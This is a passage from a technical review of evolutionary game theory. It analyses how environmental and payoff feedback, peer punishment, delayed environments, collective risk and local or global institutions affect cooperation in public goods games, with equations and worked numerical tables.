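Full defection is stable in every region and every version. With a baseline factor of 4.3, a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors around it, by 0.14 without feedback or with global feedback and by 0.12 with local feedback. A lone punisher earns another 0.04 less because it fines four defectors. Punishers can protect cooperation once it is common, but they are in a worse position than cooperators to start it.

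The next table gives the share of starting states from which the population ends in full contribution, calculated from the replicator equations for a feedback strength of 0.5.

| Baseline factor | Punishment cost γ | No feedback | Global feedback | Local feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.01 | 5% | 17% | 31% |
| 4.3 | 0.01 | 36% | 59% | 80% |
| 4.3 | 0.1 | 16% | 32% | 59% |

Wang and colleagues draw a slightly different boundary between the basins, at the states where the total share of contributors momentarily stops changing. Cooperators are still replacing punishers at those states, so a population that starts just on the full-contribution side can cross the boundary and end in defection. With γ = 0.01, their boundary overstates the basin of full contribution by up to four percentage points in these examples.

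In region III the exact boundary is a straight line across the triangle, from the tipping share of cooperators against defectors to the tipping share of punishers against defectors. In the example with r0 = 4.3, these shares are 0.75 and 0.27. The line cuts off a small triangle, the basin of defection, which covers 0.75 × 0.27, or 20 per cent, of all states.

Stronger feedback has a similar effect to a higher baseline factor. With a baseline factor of 2 and no feedback, a fine of 0.1 is too small to make anything but defection stable. Full contribution becomes stable with enough punishers once the feedback strength, k, exceeds 1 under global feedback or 0.56 under local feedback. Above 1.67, it is stable under local feedback even without punishers. When k is 2.5, 24 per cent of starting states lead to full contribution under global feedback and 73 per cent under local feedback. Without punishers,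 the game with global feedback at this strength always ended in defection.

### When fining costs as much as the fine

Wang and colleagues treat γ = β as a critical line. They argue that when γ exceeds β, punishers have no incentive to punish and the mechanism fails, although local feedback partly makes up for this. In their simulations with r0 = 4.3 and k = 0.5, more than half of all starting states still led to full contribution under local feedback, even with γ above β.

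The equations support the second point better than the first. The basins shrink gradually as γ rises, with no abrupt change at γ = β. The thresholds do not depend on γ, so the same mixtures remain stable however large γ becomes. Even when γ < β, punishers have no material incentive to punish, because they earn less than cooperators whenever defectors are present. Under local feedback, the basin is 59 per cent when γ and β are both 0.1, and drops to just below half when γ reaches 0.2. The basin stays this large because the example lies in region III, where a population close to full contribution does not need punishers to sustain contribution.

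### What happens to second-order free riders

A cooperator's advantage over a punisher is γ(n − 1)y in all three versions, so at any given share of defectors, second-order free riding has the same advantage with feedback as without it. Feedback changes how much free riding a population can sustain before defectors return. Wang and colleagues argue from the lower thresholds and larger basins that feedback eases the problem of second-order free riding by making punishment more stable and more attractive.

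Two processes reduce the share of punishers in a population where everyone contributes. The first is repeated invasion. Sasaki and Uchida point out that every time a few defectors appear and die out, the ratio of punishers to cooperators falls. If defectors start at a small share e of the population, the equations imply that each failed invasion lowers the share of punishers by about

(γ/β) × e × z(1 − z)/(z − z*),

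where z* here stands for the least stable share of punishers. The loss grows as the population nears the threshold, because the defectors take longer to die out. Suppose that punishers start at 90 per cent, each invasion begins with 1 per cent defectors, and the baseline factor is 3.5. About 90 invasions bring the punishers down to their threshold without feedback. With global feedback it takes about 510, and with local feedback about 1,030.

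The second process is random drift. With no defectors present, cooperators and punishers earn the same, so in a finite population their shares change by chance. If punishers start at 90 per cent, the probability that they drift down to the threshold before the last cooperator disappears is 0.1/(1 − z*). This is 40 per cent without feedback, 20 per cent with global feedback and 14 per cent with local feedback. Even if the cooperators disappear first, the drift can start again when a player stops punishing.

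In region II, feedback delays the return of defectors but does not rule it out. This applies to every case of global feedback in which contribution is stable. In the game without feedback, Hauert and colleagues (2004) found that the stable mixtures also depend on how players imitate. When players always copied anyone who earned more, however small the difference, or always switched to the currently best strategy, their example ended in full defection from every state that contained all three strategies.

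In region III, by contrast, the population can lose all its punishers and still repel a few defectors, but it becomes more vulnerable to large shocks. In the example with r0 = 4.3, a population of punishers recovers if fewer than 73 per cent of players switch to defection, while a population of cooperators recovers only if fewer than 25 per cent do.

The protection is also weak in a small population. The cooperators' advantage over a rare defector is only 0.04, calculated for an infinite population. In a population of 100, the defector is one of the 99 other players each cooperator can meet, which is often enough to remove this advantage. The lone defector earns 3.760, while the cooperators average 3.758. In this example, full cooperation resists a single defector only if the population has more than 105 players. Stronger feedback increases the cooperators' advantage.

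Hauert and colleagues (2004) describe a remedy that uses information to give punishers an advantage over cooperators. Players sometimes learn what kind of co-players they have, and a contributor who sees that none of the others punish occasionally withholds the contribution. A punisher's co-players never do this, so punishers earn more than cooperators even when there are no defectors. Mixtures of the two are then no longer equilibria, and selection moves the population towards punishers instead of leaving it to drift. Full punishment and full defection are both stable, and in numerical simulations the basin of attraction of full punishment could be substantial even when contributors rarely withheld their contributions. A multiplication factor that depends only on the total number of contributors cannot give punishers this advantage.

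### How common each strategy is in a finite population

Wang and colleagues (2026) extend their analysis of finite populations to the game with punishers. They again assume weak selection and rare random switches of strategy. If payoffs had no influence, each of the three strategies would be present a third of the time, so they count a strategy as favoured if it is more common than that.

When the factor depends only on the number of contributors in the group, two quantities decide the result. One is the total advantage of contributors over defectors before fines, summed over every possible mixture of the two:

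A = c(r(n)(N − n)/n − (N − 1)).

As in the game without punishers, it includes only r(n), the factor for a group in which everyone contributes. The other quantity is the total effect of fines in mixtures of punishers and defectors:

F = (β − γ)N(n − 1)/2.

With a selection strength of s, the long-run shares are

- cooperators: 1/3 + sA/9
- punishers: 1/3 + s(A + F)/9
- defectors: 1/3 − s(2A + F)/9

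Punishers and cooperators gain equally from the returns, and neither has an advantage when only the two of them are present. They differ in how they do against defectors. Each time a punisher meets a defector, the fine takes γ from the punisher and β from the defector, and only their relative earnings matter for imitation. In this setting, punishers therefore outnumber cooperators whenever β is greater than γ, with γ = β as the dividing line.

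Fines do not affect the cooperators' share of time. That share depends on how cooperators do against defectors when there are no punishers, and against punishers when there are no defectors, and nobody is fined in either case. Cooperation is therefore favoured under the same condition as without punishers, r(n) > n(N − 1)/(N − n). The time that punishers gain through fines comes entirely from defectors, so cooperators can overtake defectors more easily even though their own share is unchanged.

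With 100 players in groups of five and the usual values of β and γ, the order changes as r(n) rises:

| r(n) above | What changes |
|---|---|
| 4.26 | punishers are present more than a third of the time |
| 4.58 | punishers outnumber defectors |
| 4.89 | cooperators outnumber defectors |
| 5.21 | cooperators are present more than a third of the time |

Under the earlier condition that r0 + k stays below n, r(n) never reaches 5 in groups of five, so cooperators always stay below a third, though punishers can still do well. The next table applies the formulas to the example with r0 = 4.3 and k = 0.5, at a selection strength of 0.01. For global feedback, r0 + k/2 again replaces r(n).

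| Feedback | Cooperators | Punishers | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.4% | 33.4% | 35.2% |
| global | 31.9% | 33.9% | 34.1% |
| local | 32.5% | 34.5% | 33.1% |

Local feedback makes punishers rank first, although all the differences are small under such weak selection. Simulations of 100 players by Wang and colleagues (2026) agreed with the formulas for three return rules.

The theorem also covers returns that differ between cooperators and punishers. Only the factors for all-cooperator groups and all-punisher groups then matter. With the same values of β and γ, cooperators outnumber punishers if the cooperators' factor is more than 0.32 higher than the punishers'. A high enough factor in all-punisher groups can make punishment common even when fining is expensive. It also makes cooperation less likely to be favoured, because the factor that cooperators need rises by half as much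 as the punishers' factor.

How far these results go towards solving second-order free riding depends on the assumption of rare switching. A cooperator earns more than a punisher only when defectors are also present, and under rare switching the three strategies almost never meet. The formulas therefore leave out the situation in which cooperators gain by free riding on punishment. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) give the same reason in *Via Freedom to Coercion* for their related finding that it makes little difference whether punishers also fine cooperators who don't punish.

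The assumption of weak selection matters even more here. Hauert and colleagues (2007) studied 100 players in groups of five, with a constant factor of 3, a fine of 1 and a punishment cost of 0.3. According to the weak-selection formulas, punishers are the most common strategy at these values and defectors the rarest. Under the stronger selection that Hauert and colleagues used, the population spent practically all its time in full defection.

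Their transition probabilities show how this happens. In a population of 100, a lone cooperator takes over from punishers with probability 0.01, the same as by chance alone. A lone defector then takes over from cooperators with probability 0.08. Punishers almost never take over from defectors, because a lone punisher among defectors pays for four fines in every game. When players could also stay out of the game for a fixed income, punishers prevailed and held the population 72 per cent of the time. In the compulsory game, they prevailed only when random switching was frequent. The steady supply of defectors kept punishers active and stopped cooperators from undermining them, the opposite of the erosion that Sasaki and Uchida describe. Wang and colleagues (2026) leave stronger selection to future work, so it remains open how much feedback would change this result.

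The choice of strategies also affects how to read the percentages. Two of the three strategies contribute, so the population consists of contributors two thirds of the time even when payoffs have no influence. García and Traulsen's warning about hand-picked strategies applies here too. They ask whether models of punishment should include antisocial punishers from the start. Hauert and colleagues (2004) included a fourth strategy, players who fine defectors but contribute nothing themselves. In an infinite population without feedback, adding it did not change the stable outcomes, which were still full defection and full contribution with enough punishers.

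## An environment that carries the record of past cooperation

In the models so far, the return on a contribution depends on how many people contribute now. A fish stock or the air over a city changes more slowly than people's behavior, so its present state reflects years of restraint or overuse. Returns can therefore stay good for a while after cooperation collapses, and stay poor for a while after it recovers.

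### Two equations instead of one

To model such a delay, the environment needs an equation of its own. If e is the state of the environment, the general form is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C(x, e) − P_D(x, e))

de/dt = ε g(x, e).

The function g gives the direction in which the environment changes, and ε is how fast it changes relative to how fast strategies spread. In the two-player game of Chen and colleagues (2026), by contrast, the environment depends only on the current share of cooperators, so the first equation is enough.

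A single equation cannot produce oscillations because it assigns only one direction of change to each value of x. If the share of cooperators rises past 50 per cent, it can never fall back through that level. With a second variable for the environment, cooperation can rise at 50 per cent in one environment and fall at the same level in another.

Delay alone does not produce oscillations either. In groups of five with global feedback, a baseline factor of 2 and a feedback strength of 4, the tipping share is 0.75. Suppose the factor drifts towards 2 + 4x at one hundredth of the speed of strategy change, instead of matching that value at once. A population with 50 per cent cooperators then reaches full cooperation if the factor starts at 6, and full defection if it starts at 2. The outcome depends on the environment's history, but there are no cycles, because cooperation raises the factor and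 a higher factor favours cooperation.

Cooperation and the environment can cycle only if a rich environment favours defection. In the cycle that *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (2019) describes, defectors take over a rich environment and degrade it. Cooperators do better in the degraded environment, and as they spread, the environment recovers, which lets defectors spread again.

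Whether such a population keeps cycling can depend on ε. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, analysed games in which players choose between a low and a high impact on a shared environment. In one of their examples the environment is a pollutant that decays by itself. Call the low emitters cooperators, and let e run from 0 (dirty) to 1 (clean), with de/dt = ε(x − e). The cooperators' advantage is (1 − e)(1 + 2x) − e(1 + x), which gives these outcomes:

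| Environment | Outcome |
|---|---|
| always clean (e = 1) | full defection |
| always dirty (e = 0) | full cooperation |
| fixed at e = 0.58 | full defection or full cooperation, with a tipping share of 0.58 |
| follows x at once | stable mixture with 58% cooperators |
| follows x with ε above 0.065 | the same stable mixture |
| follows x with ε below 0.065 | limit cycle |

A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that nearby populations approach. It arises here because, at a fixed e near 0.58, each additional cooperator makes cooperating slightly more attractive. An environment that responds quickly cancels this effect, but one that responds slowly lets cooperation overshoot, and later defection.

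According to Tilman and colleagues, cycles can occur only if the incentive to follow a change that others have already made is, overall, stronger than the incentive to lead by changing first. In the simplest model of fishing, these incentives are equal, so cycles never occur, however slowly the fish stock recovers.

In an earlier model by Weitz and colleagues, oscillations occur however fast the environment changes. Tilman and colleagues attribute the difference between that model and theirs to the environment's own dynamics. In their model, the pollutant decays by itself, and this damps the oscillation more strongly when the environment changes faster. In the earlier model, the environment changes only in response to the players' strategies, so there is no such damping.

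### When the cooperators' return adjusts

Shao, Wang and Fu (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group cooperation with asymmetrical environmental feedback*, brought delayed feedback into the public goods game by giving up equal shares. Cooperators receive their part of the pool at a factor r_C and defectors at a lower, constant factor r_D. An organiser of a crowdsourcing project might reward contributors in this way, and microbes that make a public good often get first access to it. The cooperators' factor stays between a minimum and a maximum and follows

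dr_C/dt = ε(r_C − r_min)(r_max − r_C)[θ(1 − x)P_D − xP_C].

The bracket compares the defectors' total earnings, weighted by θ, with the cooperators' total earnings. The cooperators' factor falls when their total earnings grow large, as it would under a limited budget.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear eco-evolutionary games with global environmental fluctuations and local environmental feedbacks*, added an outside environment, w, which makes each further contribution add less than the last when w is below 1 (discounting) and more when it is above 1 (synergy). They call w the global environment and the feedback on r_C local. In this report's terms, the feedback on r_C is global because it depends on the earnings of the whole population, and a constant w is not feedback.

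Cooperators and defectors can coexist only where they earn the same. The bracket is zero when θ(1 − x) = x, so cooperators make up θ/(1 + θ) of the mixture, or two thirds if θ is 2. The outside environment and the speed of feedback do not affect this share, but they do affect whether the mixture is stable.

Without feedback it would not be. If r_C stays fixed at the value it has in the mixture, two thirds becomes a tipping share, because cooperators gain more than defectors from each additional contributor. (If both factors were equal and below the group size, the linear game would end in full defection as usual.) Feedback can turn the tipping share into a stable mixture, but only above a threshold speed. In the linear case, w = 1, Shao and colleagues derive

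ε* = (n − 1)(1 − x)(r_C − r_D) / [((n − 1)x + 1)(r_C − r_min)(r_max − r_C)],

with x and r_C at their values in the mixture. The numerator reflects how strongly cooperation reinforces itself, and the denominator how strongly the changing factor holds it back.

Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran the model in a poor, a neutral and a good outside environment, with groups of four, θ = 2, r_D = 1 and r_C between 1.5 and 3.5. In each environment they chose one speed below ε*, one equal to it and one above. The cooperators' factor in the table follows from their formula.

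| Outside environment w | r_C in the mixture | ε* | Stable below ε* | Also stable above ε* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.40 | 0.29 | full defection | mixture |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.44 | full defection | mixture |
| 1.2 | 1.68 | 1.06 | full defection, full cooperation | mixture |

In the poor and neutral environments, cooperation survives only if feedback is fast. Coexistence requires the fastest feedback in the good environment, because the mixture there has a factor close to the minimum of 1.5, where the factor can change only slowly. Larger groups also raise ε*.

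Full cooperation is stable in the good environment because contributing there gives a higher payoff than defecting, even when the cooperators' factor has dropped to its minimum. This requires r_D to be below 1.11. r_D would have to be below 0.67 in the neutral environment and below 0.18 in the poor one.

In the good environment, slower feedback prevents coexistence but enlarges the basin of full cooperation, probably because cooperation takes time to lower the cooperators' factor. When the factor falls slowly, cooperators can take over before the drop matters, whereas a fast drop halts their spread while defectors remain. Whether a slow response helps therefore depends on whether the population could sustain full cooperation once the response is complete.

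Jiang and colleagues (2023) found cycles when they made the outside environment, w, switch regularly between 1.3 and 0.7. In one example, the stable mixture contains 50 per cent cooperators in both environments, but the cooperators' factor is 1.87 when w is 1.3 and 2.92 when w is 0.7. After each switch, the population moves towards the new mixture, and cooperation fluctuates on the way. The outside switching drives this cycle, which disappears when w is constant. The cycle also disappears when w depends on the share of cooperators, with w at 1.3 below a threshold share and 0.7 above it. The population can then settle at a stable mixture.

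In all these runs, every group has the same cooperators' factor. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) lets resources differ from place to place in a prisoner's dilemma. There too, the population reaches an equilibrium if resources update quickly enough and oscillates otherwise.

### Whole curves of equilibria

In the models above, the environment stops changing at one particular share of cooperators. Wang, Zheng and Fu (2020), in *Steering eco-evolutionary game dynamics with manifold control*, considered an environment that also stops changing whenever the two strategies earn the same. They kept the separate factors for cooperators and defectors but replaced the bracket with

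(P_C − P_D)(a − (θP_C − P_D)),

where a and θ are constants. Since P_C − P_D now appears in both equations, every state in which it is zero is an equilibrium. These states form a curve,

r_C = r_D + (n − r_D)/((n − 1)x + 1),

which slopes downwards, because cooperators need a smaller factor to keep up with defectors when more of their co-players contribute.

Only part of the curve may be stable. Just above it, cooperators earn more than defectors, so x rises, which carries the population further from the curve. In the examples with a stable part, r_C falls at the same time, which carries the population back. The population returns to the curve if r_C falls steeply enough, and faster feedback makes the fall steeper. For groups of four with r_D = 1.5, r_C between 1.5 and 3.5, θ = 4 and a = 0, the stable part begins at

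x = (27ε + 48)/(324ε + 48).

This is 0.63 at a speed of 0.1, 0.29 at 0.5 and 0.15 at 2. In their simulations, the basin of attraction of the stable part also grew. The values of a and θ matter as much as the speed. With θ = 2 and ε = 2, the stable part starts at 0.25 if a is 0 and at 0.56 if a is 0.5, and it vanishes if a is 2.

Without feedback, the matching game again has a tipping share. If r_C is fixed at 2.5, a population with more than 50 per cent cooperators goes to full cooperation, and one with fewer goes to full defection. With feedback at a speed of 0.5, the state with 50 per cent cooperators and a factor of 2.5 is stable, as are neighbouring points on the curve. A disturbance may leave the population at one of these points, so repeated disturbances can shift the level of cooperation, much as repeated invasions erode the share of punishers in the game with fines. The curve also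 depends on an exact coincidence. If the factor also tended to recover by itself, it would no longer stay constant everywhere along the curve.

Wang and colleagues (2020) compare the unstable version of the curve with an experiment by Sanchez and Gore, who followed 60 yeast cultures through five rounds of growth and dilution. A boundary separated the cultures that survived from those that died out, and it moved up in harsher conditions, as the curve does when defectors receive a higher factor. The boundary and the curve match only in shape, because the second variable in the experiment was population density.

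Wang and colleagues (2020) also used the model to steer a simulated population from 20 per cent cooperators to full cooperation, and in another run to 50 per cent. They changed the feedback rule during the process and adjusted r_C slightly at each change. The method fails if the initial share of cooperators is too small, because the population then reaches full defection before it reaches the curve.

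### A risk that falls as people contribute

An environment can also take the form of a danger. In Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, each member of a group starts with an endowment b, and cooperators pay c towards preventing a disaster. If at least M of the n members pay, everyone keeps what is left. Otherwise they all lose it with probability ρ, the risk. As in the earlier threshold game, only a decisive contribution matters, so the cooperators' advantage is

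bρ × (probability that exactly M − 1 co-players contribute) − c.

Their examples use groups of six, a threshold of three, an endowment of 1 and a cost of 0.1. The probability that a player's contribution is decisive is 10x²(1 − x)³, which peaks when 40 per cent of the population cooperates. If the risk is constant and below 0.29, players never gain by contributing. If disaster is certain whenever a group misses the threshold, cooperation dies out when fewer than 12 per cent cooperate at the start and settles at 74 per cent when more do.

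With feedback, defectors raise the risk and cooperators lower it:

dρ/dt = ρ(1 − ρ)[u(1 − x) − x].

The constant u is the strength of the defectors' effect relative to the cooperators'. The risk stops changing when the share of cooperators is u/(1 + u). Full defection with certain disaster is stable for every u, and the other outcomes are these:

| u | Share at which the risk stops changing | Outcome besides full defection |
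|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | none |
| 2/3 | 40% | oscillation |
| 2 | 67% | 67% cooperators, with a risk of 0.61 |
| 4 | 80% | 74% cooperators, with a risk of 1 |

The dividing line is u = (M − 1)/(n − M), here two thirds. At that value, the risk stops changing exactly at the peak of the probability of being decisive. To the right of the peak, an extra cooperator makes every other contribution less likely to matter, which keeps the mixture stable. To the left, the effect reverses and any deviation grows. The speed of feedback does not affect the dividing line, because the risk, like the environment in Weitz and colleagues' model, has no damping of its own.

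Feedback can therefore destroy cooperation that a constant risk would have sustained. When u is 0.5, the risk falls as soon as more than a third of the population contributes, and players stop contributing. By the time the risk rises again, too few contributors remain for groups to reach the threshold. The population ends with no cooperators and certain disaster, although the same risk, held constant, would have kept 74 per cent of players contributing if enough had done so at the start.

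Liu and colleagues report a stable limit cycle at u = 2/3, but their equations imply only that each population near the mixture follows its own closed loop, and that a disturbance moves it to a different loop. At any other value of u, the Bendixson–Dulac test rules out closed loops, because with a suitable weighting of states the flow contracts everywhere or expands everywhere. Lasting oscillation in this version of the model therefore requires u to be exactly 2/3. Liu and colleagues found the same range of outcomes when the risk responded more sharply, falling when the share of cooperators was above a set level and rising when it was below.

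### Limit cycles when cooperation uses up its own advantage

Jiang and colleagues (2025) found limit cycles over a whole range of conditions. In their game, described earlier with a fixed environment, each group faces discounting with probability p and synergy otherwise. They then let p change with cooperation:

dp/dt = εp(1 − p)[θx − (1 − x)].

Cooperators make discounting more likely, for instance by putting pressure on limited resources, and defectors make it less likely. The value of p can settle when cooperators make up a fraction 1/(1 + θ) of the population.

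If r, the amount the first contribution adds to the pool, is below the group size, this feedback removes the only stable state with cooperation. One example has groups of five and r = 4, with each further contribution adding 40 per cent more than the last under synergy and 40 per cent less under discounting. With a fixed 20 per cent chance of discounting, the population reaches full cooperation from any starting share of cooperators above about 21 per cent. With feedback and θ = 2, only full defection is stable. At full defection, discounting disappears, so conditions are ideal for a group of cooperators, but a lone cooperator still gets back less than the cost of contributing.

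If r exceeds the group size, a lone cooperator gains, so full defection is unstable. Cooperation can then recover each time it becomes rare, so a lasting cycle is possible. With r = 6, steps of 80 per cent instead of 40 and θ = 2, cooperation and the chance of discounting rise and fall indefinitely. If the chance of discounting were fixed below one half, everyone would cooperate. With r = 7 and steps of 50 per cent, the population settles at one third cooperators.

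In this symmetric case, limit cycles occur when r lies between n and

(n/2)[(1 − δx)^−(n−2) + (1 + δx)^−(n−2)],

where δ is the size of the step and x = 1/(1 + θ). For steps of 80 per cent and θ = 2 the upper limit is 7.6, and for steps of 50 per cent it is 5.9. The speed ε does not appear in the condition. Faster feedback made the swings in p larger but hardly changed those in cooperation. Raising θ from 0.5 to 1 ended the cycle in their simulations with r = 8 and steps of 50 per cent.

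These cycles do not resolve the usual social dilemma, because with r above n and no synergy or discounting, everyone would contribute anyway. The results also assume an infinite population. In a finite one, cooperators could die out by chance when a swing leaves very few of them.

### Whether players gain from seeing the environment

The players in these models keep cooperating or keep defecting until they copy someone else, so they could not use information about the environment even if they had it. Kleshnina and colleagues gave players rules that can use such information, in the repeated two-player games introduced at the start. Each pair has its own environment, so the payoff feedback is local. A rule prescribes a move for each outcome of the previous round, and informed players' rules can prescribe different moves for the good and the poor environment.

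The researchers simulated populations of 100 players who made the wrong move 1 per cent of the time and tended to copy higher earners. They defined the value of information as the cooperation rate of informed populations minus that of uninformed ones.

The payoff feedback can support cooperation even without information. In the game where a pair leaves the poor environment only if at least one player cooperates, win-stay, lose-shift is stable if 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. Here b₁ and b₂ are the benefits of cooperation in the good and the poor environment, and c is its cost. The benefits of 1.8 and 1.3 and the cost of 1 satisfy this condition. If the environment never changed, b₁ and b₂ would be equal and the condition would become b ≥ 2c, which a benefit of 1.8 does not meet.

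Information made no difference in the 21 neutral games mentioned earlier. In 15 of them, the pair ends up in an environment it can never leave. In the other six, the players' last moves fully determine the next environment, so players can work it out for themselves. When selection was very weak, another 11 of the 64 games without chance became neutral, while information raised cooperation in 16 and lowered it in 16. In those 32 games, information raised cooperation if the number of environments where a pair stays after mutual cooperation is greater than the number where it stays after mutual defection, and lowered it otherwise.

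Under stronger selection, information usually helped, and it did sizeable harm in only two games, for some parameter values. Making one transition in each game depend on chance gave 192 families of games, and information helped in most of those too. It also helped in most of the 46,656 games in which every transition could involve chance. Among these, when ignorance was better, the difference was often small.

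Information did sizeable harm in two games, including the one with conditional return from the poor environment. Uninformed players in that game settle on win-stay, lose-shift. Informed players can also use rules that differ from it in only a few situations, and these rules spread by chance because they earn almost the same. Defectors can exploit some of these rules and occasionally invade.

Slow recovery can have a similar effect. In another game, any defection makes the environment poor, and each round of mutual cooperation restores it with probability q. Under very weak selection, the value of information is −3q(1 − q)/(64(1 + q)), a loss of at most 0.8 percentage points. Under strong selection, information tends to help when q is large and hurt when q is small.

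At q = 0.2, uninformed players almost always use win-stay, lose-shift, which keeps them cooperating in the poor environment until it recovers. Informed players can adopt a stricter version that continues mutual cooperation only in the good environment. This version displaces the original rule, but a pair that uses it stops cooperating before the environment can recover. Once the stricter version is common, less cooperative rules can spread, including unconditional defection.

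## Rewards and fines triggered by a count of cooperators

An institution can observe the level of cooperation on the players' behalf and respond by rewarding contributors or fining defectors. This is still payoff feedback for the players. The institution can count cooperators in each group separately or across the whole population, and this choice can determine whether cooperation survives.

### The collective-risk game

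Many of these models use the collective-risk game, which Liu and colleagues combined with a changing risk. Unless enough members of a group contribute, they all risk losing their endowments. The group has no multiplied pool to share, so the only benefit of contributing is a smaller chance of loss. *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) uses the game as a baseline model for shared global risks such as climate change.

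The examples here come from *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and keep the risk constant. Each group has four members and needs three contributors. The endowment is 1, and contributing costs 0.1. A player's contribution makes a difference only if exactly two of the three co-players contribute. When a share x of the population contributes, this happens with probability 3x²(1 − x), which never exceeds 4/9. With a risk of 0.2, contributing therefore saves a player at most 0.089, less than the 0.1 it costs, and contributors die out without an institution. Contributing can benefit a player only if the risk exceeds 0.225. At a risk of 0.35, a population that starts with more than 40 per cent contributors settles at 88 per cent, and one that starts lower ends with none.

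### Why a local institution starts more easily

Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, studied institutions that depend on the players' support. A supporter contributes c and also pays a fee to an institution that fines defectors. Unlike the individual punishers described earlier, supporters pay even when there is nobody to fine. The institution operates only if it has enough supporters, who are counted within each group when every group has its own institution, or across the whole population when there is a single global one. They found that local institutions sustained cooperation better than a global one and also lasted better.

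Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with an institution that could also pay rewards. They considered 100 players in groups of four, with a risk of 0.2 and a fee of 0.03. An active institution either gives every contributor 0.3, fines every defector 0.3, or splits the 0.3 between a reward and a fine. To be active, it needs the support of a quarter of the group (one player) under the local scheme, or a quarter of the population (25 players) under the global one.

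If a few supporters appear in a population of defectors, each pays 0.13 for the contribution and the fee together. The global scheme takes effect only once there are 25 supporters, so the first few earn less than the defectors and disappear.

Under the local scheme, each supporter brings an institution to its own group. If the institution fines defectors, only those in the supporter's group lose 0.3. Once supporters make up 15 per cent of the population, a defector has at least one of them among its three co-players 39 per cent of the time. The expected fine, together with the small chance that a supporter's contribution is decisive, then offsets the 0.13 that a supporter pays. If the institution pays rewards instead, even a lone supporter gains, because it pays 0.13 and receives 0.3.

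| Scheme | Share at which supporters start to displace defectors | Groups that reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| local, rewards | any | 99.87% |
| local, fines | 15% | 56.60% |
| global, rewards | 25% | 0.07% |
| global, fines | 25% | 0.07% |

The middle column follows from the payoffs in a large population. The last column gives the long-run averages that Sun and colleagues calculated for 100 players who occasionally switched strategy at random.

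Once most players contribute, cooperators start to replace the supporters of a global institution. The institution treats all contributors alike, so a supporter always earns 0.03 less than a cooperator. When fewer than 25 supporters remain, the institution closes and defectors return. Rewards and fines give identical results here because either one moves contributors 0.3 ahead of defectors.

Supporters of local fines lose ground to cooperators in the same way, but they can become rarer before defectors return. When everyone else contributes, a supporter share of about 13 per cent is enough to keep defectors out.

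Local rewards solve the problem of second-order free riding in this model. Supporters always get a reward, but cooperators can get one only in a group with a supporter. In a population of contributors, supporters therefore earn more than cooperators until they make up about 54 per cent, and the two strategies settle at that mixture.

*Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2024) analyses a group game in which contributors receive no share of their own contribution. An institution forms in a group if at least a fifth of the members support it. It fines defectors heavily and cooperators lightly, and its supporters share the running costs. Full defection is always stable, and full support is also stable if the fines exceed what supporters pay.

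In small groups, chance produces some groups with more than a fifth supporters even when supporters are rarer than that in the population. It also leaves other groups short when supporters are more common. With a cost of contributing of 1 and a fine of 3 for defectors, Ishikawa and Fontanari's equations give these tipping shares for a population of supporters and defectors:

| Largest fee a supporter may pay | Groups of ten | Very large groups |
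|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 20% |

When supporters make up exactly a fifth of the population, about half of large groups have an institution, and defectors pay 1.5 on average. If the fee is 0.2, supporters pay less than that, so they can spread even when fewer than half of the groups have an institution. If the fee is 1.5, supporters need an institution in most groups to spread, which is harder because some groups have too few supporters by chance.

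### Who pays for the rewards

The near-perfect result for local rewards depends on the assumption that the institution can hand out far more than it collects. In the stable mixture of supporters and cooperators, the members of a group together pay an average of 0.064 in fees, and the institution hands out 1.14. The model includes no source for the difference, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they do not limit the budget.

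The flexible version comes closer to a balanced budget. The institution multiplies the fees by a fixed factor and divides the result among the contributors as rewards or among the defectors as fines. With a factor of 3, a lone supporter among defectors gets back only 0.09 of the 0.13 it pays. It would profit only if the factor exceeded 4.3, so local rewards no longer emerge on their own.

Flexible incentives therefore produced a smaller improvement over the game without an institution than fixed ones did. At a risk of 0.2 and a factor of 2, almost no groups reached the target under the local scheme, whatever the mix of rewards and fines. Higher factors helped, most when the institution paid only rewards. Rewards also did better than fines under the global scheme, but local institutions were still more effective.

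With one supporter and three defectors in a group, the flexible institution's limited budget allows it to give the supporter 0.09 or fine each defector 0.03. With three supporters and one defector, it can give each supporter 0.09 or fine the defector 0.27. The reward per person is therefore larger than the fine when contributors are rare and smaller when defectors are rare. The institution that Chen and colleagues studied takes advantage of this by starting with rewards and switching to fines as cooperation spreads. That institution exists from the outset, however, whereas the one in Sun and colleagues' model has to attract supporters. Sun and colleagues suggest that rewards attract supporters better because supporters receive a share of them, but they did not test this explanation.

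### Protection that needs a quorum

Players can also support a service that protects everyone, including defectors. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of disease surveillance across borders. The paper adds such a service to a public goods game with groups of five, a multiplication factor of 2.3 and a contribution of 1.

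Each group may suffer a failure that lowers every member's payoff by 4. The probability of failure is zero with no defectors, 75 per cent with one and 94 per cent with two. Players can cooperate, defect or become protectors, who contribute like cooperators and give up another 0.4. If a group has at least two protectors, its probability of failure falls by a fraction ω, the effectiveness of protection.

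Without protectors, this game already has two stable states, full cooperation and full defection, with a tipping share of 0.54 between them. A player who defects in a group of cooperators saves 0.54 but adds 3 to its own expected loss, so full cooperation is stable. Full defection is also stable because failure is almost certain in a group of defectors, and a player would lose more by contributing than it would gain.

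A protector earns more than a cooperator only if it often completes the quorum in a group that is at risk. Its advantage is 4ωΨ − 0.4, where Ψ is the chance that exactly one of the four co-players is a protector, with each such case weighted by the probability of failure. Ψ is close to zero when protectors are rare, because a protector's group usually contains no other protector. It is also close to zero when nearly everyone is a protector, because the co-players complete the quorum on their own and few groups contain defectors.

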